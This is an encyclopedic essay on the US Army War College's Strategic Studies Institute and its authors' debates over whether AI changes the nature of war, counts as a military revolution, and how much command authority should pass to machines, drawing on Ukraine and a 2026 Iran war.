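# The US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute on AI, Deterrence, Escalation and the Changing Character of War

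## The institute, its journal and the terms of the debate

The Strategic Studies Institute (SSI) is the research institute of the US Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, where the Army educates officers for its most senior posts. Its writers study rivals, wars and weapons, and since at least the 1990s they have argued over whether new technology changes war itself or only the way armies fight it. That argument now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that does tasks that would otherwise need human perception or judgement. The answers bear on what the Army buys, what it teaches its commanders, and how the United States tries to keep a crisis from turning into a war.

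### The institute and its outlets

SSI works primarily for the leaders of the Army and of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). According to its *Who We Are* page, it also sends its studies to Congress, the media, universities and other think tanks. Its staff are civilian research professors and serving officers, but in most years outsiders write about half of what it publishes. SSI also writes shorter reports at the request of Army leaders and usually limits who may see them, so its public work on AI may not include all of its advice on the subject.

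The Strategic Studies Institute (SSI) has most likely taken a new name. Its director, C. Anthony Pfaff, signed the foreword to the US Army War College's *Academic Year 2026–27 Annual Estimate of the Strategic Security Environment* (2026) as director of the "Strategic Research and Assessment Department". However, the SSI website uses a nearly identical name, "Strategic Research and Analysis Department", for one unit within the institute.

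The US Army War College Press publishes most of SSI's long work. Its monographs are usually 25 to 90 pages long and make policy recommendations, and SSI also produces three to five books a year. The Press also produces the peer-reviewed quarterly *Parameters*, which the War College has published since 1971, according to the journal's *Mission Statement*. Under the guidance in *About This Journal*, articles should be 4,500–5,000 words plus footnotes and are intended for War College graduates, other senior officers, officials and academics. The journal's boards include scholars from Johns Hopkins, Princeton and King's College London as well as War College faculty.

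In the 2026–27 edition of the *Annual Estimate*, fourteen War College authors look one to two years ahead, first region by region and then at strategic competition, national preparedness and force modernisation. The volume ends with 105 research questions that 47 Army and joint organisations want answered. Pfaff presents it as a way to see more clearly what might happen, not as a prediction. It is best read as a research agenda, and its claims are supported by less argument than they would be in a monograph.

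Several podcasts, including *Decisive Point*, *Conversations on Strategy* and *SSI Live*, are also useful for hearing authors defend their positions, but they often repeat printed work. For example, an August 2023 episode on the ethics of trusting AI drew on an already published monograph and *Parameters* article.

The college also publishes *War Room*, a separate online magazine with its own editor in chief, the historian J.P. Clark, who has the final word on what appears. Anyone may submit. According to War Room's *Write for Us* (2026), articles should run to 1,200–1,800 words and use hyperlinks instead of endnotes, and they do not go through full peer review. The magazine usually publishes at least one article and one podcast episode a week. Articles in *Parameters* must satisfy referees as well as an editor, which matters when articles in the two outlets conflict over evidence.

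### Whose views these are

*Parameters* is an official Army periodical, and the Secretary of the Army has approved spending public money to print it. Its disclaimer nonetheless describes the contents as "unofficial expressions of opinion", and the monographs carry a similar notice. In the front matter of *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026), the Press grants its authors full academic freedom so long as they do not disclose classified information, endanger operations or misrepresent official policy. Authors may therefore contradict the Army, the Press and one another, and nothing in this literature can be taken as the Army's own view.

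The freedom may be more limited in practice. The American Prospect reported that in 2005, under attack for perceived criticism of the Iraq War, SSI professors feared for the institute and stopped giving interviews. *Academic Freedom Is a National Security Imperative*, a 2026 opinion piece in Proceedings, accused the service academies and war colleges of weakening their commitment to free inquiry over the previous year, citing cancelled courses, disinvited speakers and lists of words for professors to avoid. Neither episode concerned AI, but both suggest that when an SSI author does not criticise a current policy, the reason may be caution rather than agreement.

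Pfaff is a retired Army colonel with a doctorate in philosophy who taught at West Point and later served as director for Iraq on the National Security Council staff, according to the Strategic Studies Institute's *Dr. C. Anthony Pfaff* profile. He writes on AI more often than any other SSI author. He also directs both SSI and the Press, and he edits *Parameters*. In August 2026 the Press published his monograph on AI in command, and later that month *Parameters* opened its autumn issue with his commentary on the same theme. The monograph carries a notice of peer review, and his holding these posts does not discredit the work. But because one author wrote several of these publications, a reader who merely counts titles will overestimate how many people in Carlisle share his view.

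### The vocabulary of war

Much of the debate starts from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared posthumously in 1832. His modern readers separate the nature of war from its character. They hold that all wars share the same nature, which is organised violence for political ends, shaped by passion, chance and policy. The character of war is how people fight in a given period, and it changes with technology, organisation and society. Drones have changed the character of the Russia-Ukraine War by changing how each army moves, hides and kills. Russia's purposes remain political, as in earlier wars. According to Pfaff's summary in Parameters' *From the Editor in Chief* (2026), Tewfik Hamel reads Russian attrition as a means to exhaust Ukraine, divide its Western supporters and force recognition of Russia's claims to status.

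Clausewitz's trinity consists of the three forces he saw in every war: passion, chance and political reason. The Falklands War of 1982 involved all three. Anger at the Argentine landing drove British opinion, and by chance several Argentine bombs struck British ships without exploding. Political reason limited the war, since Britain fought to recover the islands and not to conquer Argentina. The trinity gives an author grounds for saying that AI is changing war's nature if they think it can remove one of these forces, and for denying it if they think all three survive.

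A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a combined change in technology, organisation and doctrine (how an army teaches its soldiers to fight) that makes older ways of fighting obsolete. The standard illustration is the German campaign of May 1940. France had more tanks than Germany, and many of them had better armour and guns. But Germany had concentrated its tanks in armoured divisions with radios, motorised infantry and air support, and its commanders drove them deep behind the French front. The revolution depended on this organisation and doctrine as well as on the tank. By the same reasoning, an AI system, however impressive, amounts to an RMA only when an army reorganises around it and gains a decisive advantage.

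### The vocabulary of deterrence and command

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker afterwards. If China were considering an invasion of Taiwan, rocket launchers on the island that could sink the landing ships would be a means of denial. A threat to cut China off from Western markets would be a means of punishment, because losing those markets would hurt China even if the landing succeeded. Punishment depends much more than denial on whether the attacker believes the threat, since denial rests on what the defender can do during the attack.

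Where deterrence fails, the worry becomes escalation, the growth of a conflict in violence or extent. Writers on the subject sort it by what the people responsible intended:

- Deliberate escalation is a step that a government takes knowing that it will enlarge the conflict. In early 1917 Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare although its leaders expected that this would probably bring the United States into the war.
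- Inadvertent escalation begins with a deliberate act that crosses a line its author did not know the other side had drawn. An air force might bomb a radar station to clear a path for its aircraft, unaware that the enemy relies on the same radar for warning of nuclear attack and will take the bombing for the start of one.
- Accidental escalation begins with an act that no one in authority intended. In March 2022 India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. Pakistan held its fire, but had it struck back, the fighting would have grown out of an accident.

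Different causes of escalation need different remedies. A threat of retaliation may stop a government from escalating on purpose, but it does nothing about a faulty launch procedure and may make a misread signal more dangerous. The same AI system could reduce accidents while adding to misunderstandings, so it is not enough to ask whether AI makes escalation more or less likely in general.

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Missile submarines contribute to it because an attacker who cannot find them cannot disarm their owner, and so gains little by striking first. Strategic stability is broader and combines crisis stability with weak incentives for an arms race. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 aimed both to strengthen crisis stability and to weaken those incentives. By limiting missile defences, it kept Washington and Moscow confident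 that they could retaliate and gave them less reason to build extra missiles to overwhelm each other's defences.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the sensors, links and procedures used to warn, order and restrain nuclear forces. Their importance is clearest when a part fails, as on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged the alarm to be false and reported it as a malfunction. Analysts elsewhere are working on the same problem. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) returned to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks.

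A decision-support system is software that sorts information or proposes options while a person decides. For example, a program may mark a likely tank in drone footage and leave an officer to choose what to do about it. Mission command is the Army's practice of stating an intent and letting subordinates choose how to carry it out. A brigade commander may order a battalion to keep the enemy from crossing a river by dawn and let the battalion decide whether to blow up the bridge or defend it. The practice depends on trust in the subordinate's judgement, so it becomes awkward when part of that judgement comes from a machine.

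### How AI entered the literature

In April 2009 about 135 people attended SSI's twentieth annual strategy conference, which was on emerging technologies. AI had one of the six panels, alongside biotechnology, nanotechnology, robotics and alternative energy. The conference report, *Strategic Implications of Emerging Technologies* (Echevarria, 2009), compiled by SSI professor Antulio Echevarria and published that June, covers the AI panel in a single paragraph. According to the report, Brian Shaw of the National Defense Intelligence College defined intelligence as the ability to discern, for instance between ethical and unethical behaviour, and not merely to perform. The panel was unsure whether computers had reached the point of forming an identity of their own. Christopher Coker of the London School of Economics thought that they probably never would, and that programming a warrior's code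 into machines was hardly feasible, because they lack the emotional and cultural "wiring" of human beings.

The robotics panel came closer to the later debate. Peter W. Singer of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked how armies would control increasingly autonomous weapons and how those weapons would reliably tell friend from foe. He also asked what message a country sends its enemies when it risks machines in place of its own soldiers, a question about deterrence that the report does not pursue. In a separate talk, Peter A. Wilson of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, discussed military revolutions from 1914 to 2014. The closing panel held that no technology can substitute for sound policy and flexible strategy.

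For years afterwards AI was a minor subject in Carlisle. On the list of publications that the Strategic Studies Institute keeps under the tag "AI", nothing stands between June 2009 and June 2024, and a companion list under the full term "artificial intelligence" goes back only to February 2023. Tags are a crude measure, and they miss Frank Hoffman's "Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?", which appeared in the Winter 2017–18 issue of Parameters. Still, most of the relevant titles are recent:

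- *Trusting AI*, a monograph by Pfaff and colleagues (February 2023)
- "Minotaurs, Not Centaurs", a *Parameters* article by Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke (2023)
- *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies ...*, an SSI study of how such software could help Army staffs follow a battle and plan their next moves (July 2025)
- "Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter", a *Parameters* commentary by A. Blair Wilcox and Pfaff (December 2025)
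- *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff's monograph (August 2026)

The Autumn issue of *Parameters* came out on 28 August 2026 with a forum on AI. It includes "Can AI Pass the US Army War College?" by Kevin M. Boyce, John A. Nagl and Kristan J. Wheaton, and "Constraint Breeds Lethality" by Branko Ruzic. Pfaff's commentary, "From Reliability to Fit", opens the same issue. The titles are mainly about command and planning, with a smaller group on terrorism. None of the titles on the two SSI lists links AI to deterrence or nuclear weapons.

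These authors disagree on three questions. The first is whether AI changes only the character of war or also its nature, and whether the change is large enough to count as a revolution in military affairs (RMA). The second is how much of the work of command, from sorting reports to choosing targets, commanders should leave to machines whose reasoning they often cannot inspect. The third is whether AI makes deterrence firmer and crises safer, or shortens the time for decision and adds ways in which a conflict, including a nuclear one, could escalate without anyone choosing it.

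## Does AI change the nature of war, or amount to a revolution?

The *Parameters* contributors who address this question agree that new machines are changing how armies fight. Their remaining disagreement is partly about evidence from Ukraine and Iran, and a good deal of it arises because they use "nature" and "revolution" in different senses.

### The case that AI reaches war's nature

F. G. Hoffman makes the fullest version of this case in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (*Parameters*, Winter 2017–18). Hoffman, a former Marine infantry officer at the National Defense University, builds on the work of the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray, who counted five military revolutions, from the rise of the modern state to nuclear weapons. He adds information as the sixth and autonomy as the seventh. A military revolution in this sense is an upheaval in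 politics and society that nobody controls or foresees. It is larger than a revolution in military affairs (RMA), which an army can plan and carry out.

Hoffman's argument depends on the idea that war's nature can change by degrees. He takes this idea from a 2003 SSI study by Echevarria, who argued that new weapons can raise or lower the violence and uncertainty of war but will probably never eliminate them. Clausewitz compared passion, chance and policy to three magnets with an object hanging between them. If one magnet grows stronger, the object moves differently, even though all three remain.

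On passion, Hoffman expects governments to use AI to inflame or pacify populations at home and abroad by sending more messages, better tailored to each reader. Robots at the front could instead make citizens lose interest in a war because their sons and daughters are safe, and a government may then start wars over minor interests and keep them going for longer. The evidence on this since 2017 is mixed. Ukraine relies heavily on drones, but its civilians raise money to buy them, so drones have if anything made people more involved in the war. Hoffman's prediction fits wars of choice better, but public detachment from such wars predates AI. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat.

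In Hoffman's account, AI changes the sources of chance in war but does not reduce it much. Machines do not tire or panic, so some mistakes should disappear from the lower levels of a fight. New mistakes come from mechanical faults, software that degrades, systems that learn something their makers did not intend, and enemies who plant false data. Software may sharpen a commander's *coup d'oeil*, Clausewitz's term for grasping at a glance what others see only after long study, but a headquarters with a corrupted database will miscalculate more often, however quickly it works.

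Hoffman is most persuasive on policy. Unmanned strikes make it politically easier to go to war, and very fast attacks push governments to authorise responses in advance. He asks whether political direction is then only delegated, or is weakened or lost. If self-learning weapons began to act independently, violence might no longer serve anyone's policy, and war would have lost one of Clausewitz's three forces.

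Hoffman does not think this will happen. He concludes that autonomy "will change the nature of war in several ways", but that war's essence as politically directed violence will endure. These conclusions are compatible only if "nature" includes the relative strength of the three forces and "essence" means only that all three are present. His forecast was tentative. In a 2019 talk on the same theme, FPRI's *Healthy Skepticism about the Future of Disruptive Technology and Modern War*, he called the seventh revolution a thought experiment. The *Parameters* article also misjudged the timing. It put deep-learning AI at least a decade away, but little more than eight years later the US military was using AI to rank targets in Iran.

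Hoffman's later work is more cautious about whether AI changes war's nature. His article in the journal Orbis, *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2019), called that nature "largely enduring" but not immutable. *AI's impact on war's enduring nature* (Hoffman and D'Amelio, 2023) revisited the article after generative AI arrived, and concluded that AI would affect war's essential nature to a degree without substantially altering it. Hoffman is the best-known advocate of the view that AI affects war's nature, but his claims did not become bolder as the technology improved. By June 2026 he was instead revising Clausewitz's theory. *The Pentagonian Test* (Hoffman, 2026) proposes expanding Clausewitz's scheme and considers the roles of economics and technology.

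### The case that only the character changes

In *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (2025), Colonel Erik Davis, a US Army special operations officer, also sees a transformation, but only in war's character. He starts from the falling price of computing. A GPS receiver costs 0.13 per cent of what the Army's portable set cost in 1980. As parts became cheaper, people found more uses for them, which drew in more investment and cut prices again. Economists call this Jevons's Paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient engines increased the demand for coal.

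The result is a weapon that armies can afford to waste. By Davis's figures, an army could buy more than 130 first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, for the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile. If only one in ten succeeds, the army still gets 13 hits. A single operator can attack an approaching tank six times before it is close enough to fire back. Davis calls the consequence the "mass effect": troops must gather to take or hold ground, but doing so is deadly on a battlefield full of cheap drones.

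He explains the dilemma with two models of combat. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, devised the older one around the First World War for battles of continuous fire. When every soldier can aim at any enemy, each side loses people at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting. A force of 200 facing an equally skilled force of 100 inflicts losses twice as fast on an enemy half its size, which gives it a fourfold advantage. If they fought to the finish, the larger force would have about 173 soldiers left (the square root of 200² − 100²). Doubling a force's numbers quadruples its fighting power, while doubling the quality of its weapons only doubles it, so the model favours concentrating forces.

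Captain Wayne Hughes of the US Navy saw that missiles do not behave this way. They arrive in a salvo, many at once, and a defender can shoot some of them down. A simplified form of his model is:

losses = (accurate shots − interceptions) ÷ hits needed per unit

Suppose, for illustration, that a defender can intercept 12 shots and that 2 hits destroy a unit. A salvo of 12 accurate shots destroys nothing. A salvo of 20 gets 8 shots through and destroys 4 units, while a salvo of 30 gets 18 through and destroys 9, so firing 50% more shots more than doubles the loss. Once a salvo exceeds what the defender can intercept, every two additional accurate shots destroy another unit, and a weaker side that fires first can cripple a stronger one. Dispersal helps because scattered units are harder to find, which means fewer shots are accurate. If only 14 of the 30 shots were accurate, the defender would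 lose one unit. The formula does not account for one drawback of dispersal, which is that scattered units cannot easily protect one another with their interceptors.

Davis thinks both models apply on the same battlefield, in different places. Far from the objective, where drones can reach a force that cannot yet shoot back, Hughes's model applies and troops should spread out. Once the troops have blinded or suppressed the enemy's drones, Lanchester's model applies for a short time, and they should mass, take the objective and scatter again. This changes tactics a great deal, but not the purpose of the attack or the fear and luck involved in it.

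AI plays only a supporting role in this account. It helps drones spot and track vehicles and steer themselves over the last stretch, but Davis notes that most of the processing happens on the ground, because a powerful chip would drain a drone's battery in about ten seconds. His evidence shows more about how cheap computing has changed the character of war than about AI's effect on it. Not everyone accepts that this change amounts to a revolution. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concluded that drones in Ukraine fell short of a revolution in military affairs, partly because humans still piloted most of them and each side quickly matched the other's innovations. The second reason has held up better than the first, because Ukraine has since fielded drones that finish their attacks without a pilot.

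*Strategic Theory and Clausewitz's Trinitarian Test* (Milevski, 2026) gives a more general reason to doubt that technology alters war's nature, though it is not about AI. Lukas Milevski, a historian at Leiden University, argues that any theory of war must account for all three parts of Clausewitz's trinity, which are passion, chance and policy, and that a theory favouring one at the expense of the others will mislead. Every strategy contains a theory of how it will succeed, so this test applies to war plans too. Russia's plan for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine failed on passion, because Moscow overlooked the national feeling that its own aggression had stirred up since 2014, and on chance, because the plan left no room for accidents.

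By the same test, a plan that relies on AI to remove uncertainty or make resistance pointless would be a bad one. But the test cannot prove that the three forces are permanent. Milevski bases that claim on the record of past wars. He allows one possible exception, an AI "capable of doing strategy", which he describes as a nonhuman, alien intelligence.

### What counts as "nature"

How far Hoffman and Davis disagree depends heavily on what "the nature of war" means. Under the strict definition, AI would have to remove one of the three forces to change war's nature, and neither author shows that it has. If the term also covers the proportions among the forces, then most important weapons have changed war's nature, and the claim that AI does so is easier to prove but much less striking.

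Clausewitz's text does not settle whether the nature of war can change. Emile Simpson's *Clausewitz's Theory of War and Victory in Contemporary Conflict* (2017) points out that the neat division between a permanent nature and a changing character is not quite Clausewitz's, since he wrote that war changes its nature somewhat in each case. Simpson reads "nature" as the abstract idea of war as a duel that drives both sides to extremes, and the trinity as a way to sort the reasons why real wars stop short of that. Echevarria, in *Military Strategy Magazine*, adds that in 1812 and 1813 Clausewitz claimed that the nature of war had changed. Authors who call it immutable may be right, but they cannot rely on Clausewitz's authority to show it.

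In a note, Davis describes war as a contest of wills "fought by humans for political ends". *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic (2026), reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, foresees robots doing all the fighting in zones empty of people. Under Davis's own definition, such a conflict would either have a new nature or not be war at all. Under Hoffman's, it would still be war if people chose its purposes.

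This suggests asking whether people still decide what the violence is for, which is a sharper test than the presence of robots. A contributor to Military Strategy Magazine grants that the AI of the time left the trinity intact, but questions whether general AI, able to match people across most kinds of thinking, would do so. The contributor was replying to an earlier article by Alloui-Cros, who had argued that AI is a tool that cannot make complex decisions. That premise looks weaker now that militaries are preparing to use AI agents, which take actions as well as give advice. The question remains open outside Carlisle too. In *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) warns that people may soon lose control of whole areas of military operations, but still treats AI's effect on war's nature as a matter of debate.

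### The case that technology alone makes no revolution

After the 1991 Gulf War, many American officers expected precision weapons and computer networks to bring about a revolution in military affairs (RMA). In their 1995 SSI study *Strategy and the Revolution in Military Affairs*, Steven Metz and James Kievit distinguished minor revolutions from major ones. A single technical or social change can set off a minor revolution, which mainly affects the battlefield, whereas a major revolution combines several changes over a longer period and also affects strategy. By that standard, a better targeting program might produce a minor revolution and leave strategy largely unchanged.

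Colin Gray's 2006 monograph for SSI, *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare*, emphasized context. It argued that politics and society limit the value of a new way of fighting, and that opponents always look for an antidote. According to an account of his thought in Military Strategy Magazine, Gray complained that the RMA debate dwelt on technology and neglected war as a "political phenomenon and a social institution".

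Ruzic applies this argument to AI. He thinks the United States has better technology than its rivals but worse institutions for using it. American defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to use, while rivals adapt in six to eighteen months. In his view, the Pentagon rewards accuracy and reliability in testing, but should also consider the cost of each result in combat and how quickly a weapon can be changed once the enemy finds a counter to it.

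His main example is the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles over an area and then dives onto its target. Open-source trackers recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024, at $30,000–35,000 per drone, for a total of $84–98 million. That is roughly the price of three American MQ-9 Reaper drones. Many of the targets were guns, radars and air-defence launchers that cost millions of dollars each. Russia claimed that 77.7 per cent of the Lancets hit, but that figure comes from one side in the war, and some of the hits will have left a vehicle repairable.

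Ruzic proposes that programme managers report "cost-per-effect", the total cost of a programme divided by the results it achieves in battle. He compares a $30 million Reaper that destroys 100 targets, at $300,000 each, with a $30,000 munition that destroys one. The comparison favours the munition by assuming that it never fails and ignoring the Reaper's surveillance, but it favours the Reaper by leaving out the price of its missiles. If Russia's hit rate is accurate and half of all hits destroy the target, each kill by the munition would cost about $77,000, and its cost advantage would shrink from tenfold to about fourfold.

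The title of Ruzic's article goes further than the evidence supports. He says that scarcity can also degrade an army, and that Russian secrecy hides how often the weapons fail. He infers his account of China from exercises and published doctrine. China also has abundant money and advanced industry, so if it adapts as quickly as he believes, rapid adaptation cannot require hardship. The cases share a short path from the front line back to the factory.

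Other sources support that narrower point. In a Carnegie Endowment study (2026) of barriers to military AI, a former Army aviation officer found AI playing a growing role in intelligence analysis and decision support but expected wider adoption to be harder, especially in autonomous machines. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a book chapter listed by RAND, likewise suggests that how far AI upsets the military balance depends partly on culture, organisation and doctrine. Ukraine has gone furthest in reorganising. Its Brave1 programme moves commercial technology into combat within weeks, and programmers work close to the units that use their software. Ruzic doubts that any country could copy the whole system without a comparable war.

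### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel gave AI a much larger role in their war on Iran, which lasted from 28 February to 8 April 2026. Some commentators called it the "first AI war" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), while others were more impressed by Iran's cheap drones. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026), which CNAS summarised that April, describes AI tools that combined intelligence, helped rank targets and assembled packages of strikes. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that the main program, the Maven Smart System, also helped choose the weapons. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets during the war. US Central Command claimed more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and 5,000 within ten days, a pace that a contributor to Small Wars Journal thought no human staff could have matched.

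The war achieved little politically. The Stimson Center lists President Trump's stated aims as eliminating Iran's ballistic missiles, destroying its navy, ending its support for armed groups abroad and keeping it from ever acquiring a nuclear weapon. He later demanded unconditional surrender. Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region during the war. In June, Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) found that the regime was still in place and held the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil.

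In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Noema, August 2026), the defence analyst John Arquilla blames the strategy that AI was used to support. He argues that bombing an enemy's homeland has seldom won a war by itself, citing Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban held out under strategic bombing and fell only when aircraft began to support fighters on the ground. Faster targeting does not help if destroying the targets will not make the enemy give in. Breaking Defense (2026) carried a similar explanation, that bombing hardened the regime's resolve and Iran needed only to make the United States feel that the war was not worth winning. Milevski does not discuss Iran, but a plan that overlooked this reaction would have failed his test on passion, as Russia's did.

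Chance also mattered. On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, killing 150 people by Arquilla's count and more than 170 by Klare's. Arquilla attributes the strike to targeting data that dated from before the school opened a decade earlier and that nobody had checked against recent satellite images. Hoffman predicted something similar for a headquarters that works quickly from a faulty database.

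Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, reads the campaign differently. In Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, he argues that the value of air power depends on the objective, the time available and the enemy's resilience. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), he believes the United States failed to exploit the pace of its first strikes and so gave Iran time to recover. If Schmitt is right, AI provided an advantage that commanders and politicians wasted. Nobody can say how the campaign would have gone without AI, so its outcome does not show how much the software contributed.

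Iran is therefore good evidence that AI tools alone don't make a revolution, but weaker evidence that an AI revolution is impossible. Maven sped up an existing Air Force procedure, in support of an idea about bombing that dates from the 1920s. Like France in 1940, the United States had excellent machines but used them under an old doctrine. Arquilla does expect a transformation, but from uses like those in Ukraine, where one operator can guide several drones towards a battle and let AI carry out the final attack, even when jamming cuts the radio link.

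Whether any of this counts as a revolution in military affairs (RMA) depends on the test. If the test is the tools used, the war on Iran qualified from its first day. If the test is political results, it failed, but so did Germany's 1940 campaign, because Germany went on to lose the war. A fairer test is whether a military has reorganised and gained a decisive advantage, as Germany had when it defeated France in six weeks. Ukraine comes closest on organisation, and its drones have helped to slow a larger army almost to a halt. But any advantage tends to be short-lived, because by Davis's account each side often adapts to the other's innovations in less than twelve weeks.

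## How much should commanders leave to machines?

Armies already use software to find and rank targets, so the institute's writers mostly disagree about which decisions a commander may hand over entirely to machines, and whether people will keep real control of the rest.

### The speed problem

Long before today's software existed, *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (Adams 2001) set out the main argument for handing decisions to machines. Thomas Adams, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, predicted that weapons would become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. He pointed to the Navy's Phalanx gun, which could already search for, track and fire at incoming missiles without human help.

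Commanders may end up letting machines fire without approval even if none of them wants to. If one army's machines respond in two seconds while the other army's wait ten for an officer's approval, the second army will keep losing until it drops the approval. Suppose that missiles flying at one kilometre per second come into view 20 kilometres from a ship, giving the crew 20 seconds to respond. An officer who needs eight seconds to judge each missile has time to judge only two. If four are coming, the officer must let the guns fire without approval or risk losing the ship.

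Adams was right about the direction of change but expected it too soon. In 2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned within ten years, and the military fell far short. Adams's argument also weakens as decisions get larger. A general choosing where to land a division usually has days, so an answer in two seconds is worth little more than one in an hour.

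Targeting lies between these cases. US forces claimed 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers worked in parallel, and they had presumably chosen some targets long before, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each strike. But at such a pace, human approval can easily become a formality.

### Should AI have the power to decide?

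Adams expected speed to force armies to delegate to machines. Gerras and Hill (2024) add that machines may make better judgements. Stephen Gerras, a retired colonel, teaches behavioural science at the War College. Andrew Hill teaches strategic management there and founded War Room, which published their three-part series. They call the "indispensable superiority of human intuition" a dangerous assumption that the facts do not justify. They think the rise of military AI with real authority is inevitable. In a later War Room podcast, *Beyond Intuition*, they discussed the bottlenecks created when people must approve each step, including decisions to kill.

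Their case is strongest when machines are compared with the commanders an army actually has, who may be tired, frightened and badly informed. A general may lead troops in one major war or none, and so has few chances to learn which hunches were sound. A program can practise far more often. AlphaGo, which beat human masters at the board game Go, found strategies it had not encountered in human play. But unlike Go, war has no fixed rules or clear winner.

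Hill and Dustin Blair developed the point in a 2025 article that Pfaff discusses, published in the online magazine War on the Rocks. Their example is Ulysses S. Grant's Vicksburg campaign of 1863. Grant left his supply lines behind, crossed the Mississippi without a protected line of retreat and moved between two enemy forces. The plan broke the accepted rules but worked. An AI adviser might offer a plan just as strange and good, and a commander relying on experience would reject it.

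Pfaff replies that Grant may have been gambling under political pressure. People also remember gambles that paid off more fondly than ones that destroyed an army, so Vicksburg cannot show that strange advice is usually good. It does illustrate the commander's difficulty, because neither Grant nor his doubting subordinate, William Tecumseh Sherman, could independently work out the plan's chances beforehand.

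### When machines direct people

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), the philosophers Robert Sparrow, of Monash University in Australia, and Adam Henschke, of the University of Twente in the Netherlands, reach a similar conclusion from the state of robotics. They are responding to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compared human-machine teams to centaurs, with a human head directing a powerful body. They expect more teams to resemble minotaurs, which have a bull's head on a human body, with AI setting the goals and people doing the physical work.

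They think so because software's ability to sort data and set priorities has improved faster than robots' ability to cross mud or clear a building. Amazon's warehouses already work this way. An algorithm decides where to store goods to save time, so workers cannot find an item until a handheld device directs them to it. An artillery crew could similarly end up towing and loading a gun while a machine chooses the targets.

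A machine can end up directing soldiers without anyone putting it in command. Suppose a squad wears headsets on which AI marks likely threats. Because it draws on drones and satellites, the AI usually has more information than any soldier on the ground, and a soldier who ignores it puts the others at risk. People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, which is known as automation bias. Eventually the soldiers treat its advice as orders. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that people already defer like this to Phalanx and to its land-based relative, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds and under US doctrine needs a person to authorise each engagement. If so, a rule requiring human approval is not proof that a human is in control.

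Sparrow and Henschke see serious moral reasons to accept minotaurs, which would reduce deaths from friendly fire, expose soldiers to less danger and help an army with a just cause to win. But a machine that sends soldiers to die seems bound to violate Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat people merely as tools. Sparrow and Henschke reply that human generals also sacrifice lives for larger purposes, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist.

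That reply is incomplete, because a general can explain an order and stand trial for it. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to assign blame to someone further up the chain of command. That would settle who is punished, but it would give a dead soldier's parents little reason to think anyone had weighed their child's life. They also warn that anyone who objects to machines commanding soldiers will find it hard to defend letting machines kill the enemy.

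The forecast depends on robots remaining clumsy. If they improve as quickly as Ukraine's defence minister expects, an army could use machines to carry out orders as well as to give them. Whether a team counts as a minotaur or a centaur also depends on where one draws its boundary. A squad led by AI looks like a minotaur, but if a human captain commands that AI, the company as a whole may still be a centaur.

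### From trust to fit

Pfaff wants people to keep making the important judgements, but he has changed his mind about what that requires. In *Trusting AI* (2023), he and his colleagues treated trust largely as a matter of expertise. Most knowledge of AI lay in companies and universities, so they wanted the Army to make that knowledge part of its own professional expertise. Officers could then understand their systems well enough to answer for the results.

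By August 2026, Pfaff had concluded that a reliable machine and a well-trained officer were not enough. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), he accepts the usual grounds for trust, such as testing and a good record, when software identifies vehicles, because an analyst can check the picture and engineers can retrain the program if it was wrong. But nobody can check a prediction of what the enemy will do next month. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a coincidence in the data.

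Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which more data cannot resolve in this way. Locating an enemy battery is a puzzle, and working out why the enemy put it there is usually a mystery. Drawing on John Zerilli and colleagues, he also warns that as software becomes more reliable, people watch it less closely and lose the skills they would need to correct it.

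Pfaff proposes judging the combination of people, data and software by its "fit", or how well it helps a commander understand and adapt to a particular environment. He compares it to a living thing such as a mosquito, which senses very little of the world but enough to survive. His monograph begins with armoured vehicles in a contested valley, spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. These vehicles can illustrate all three kinds of fit he describes.

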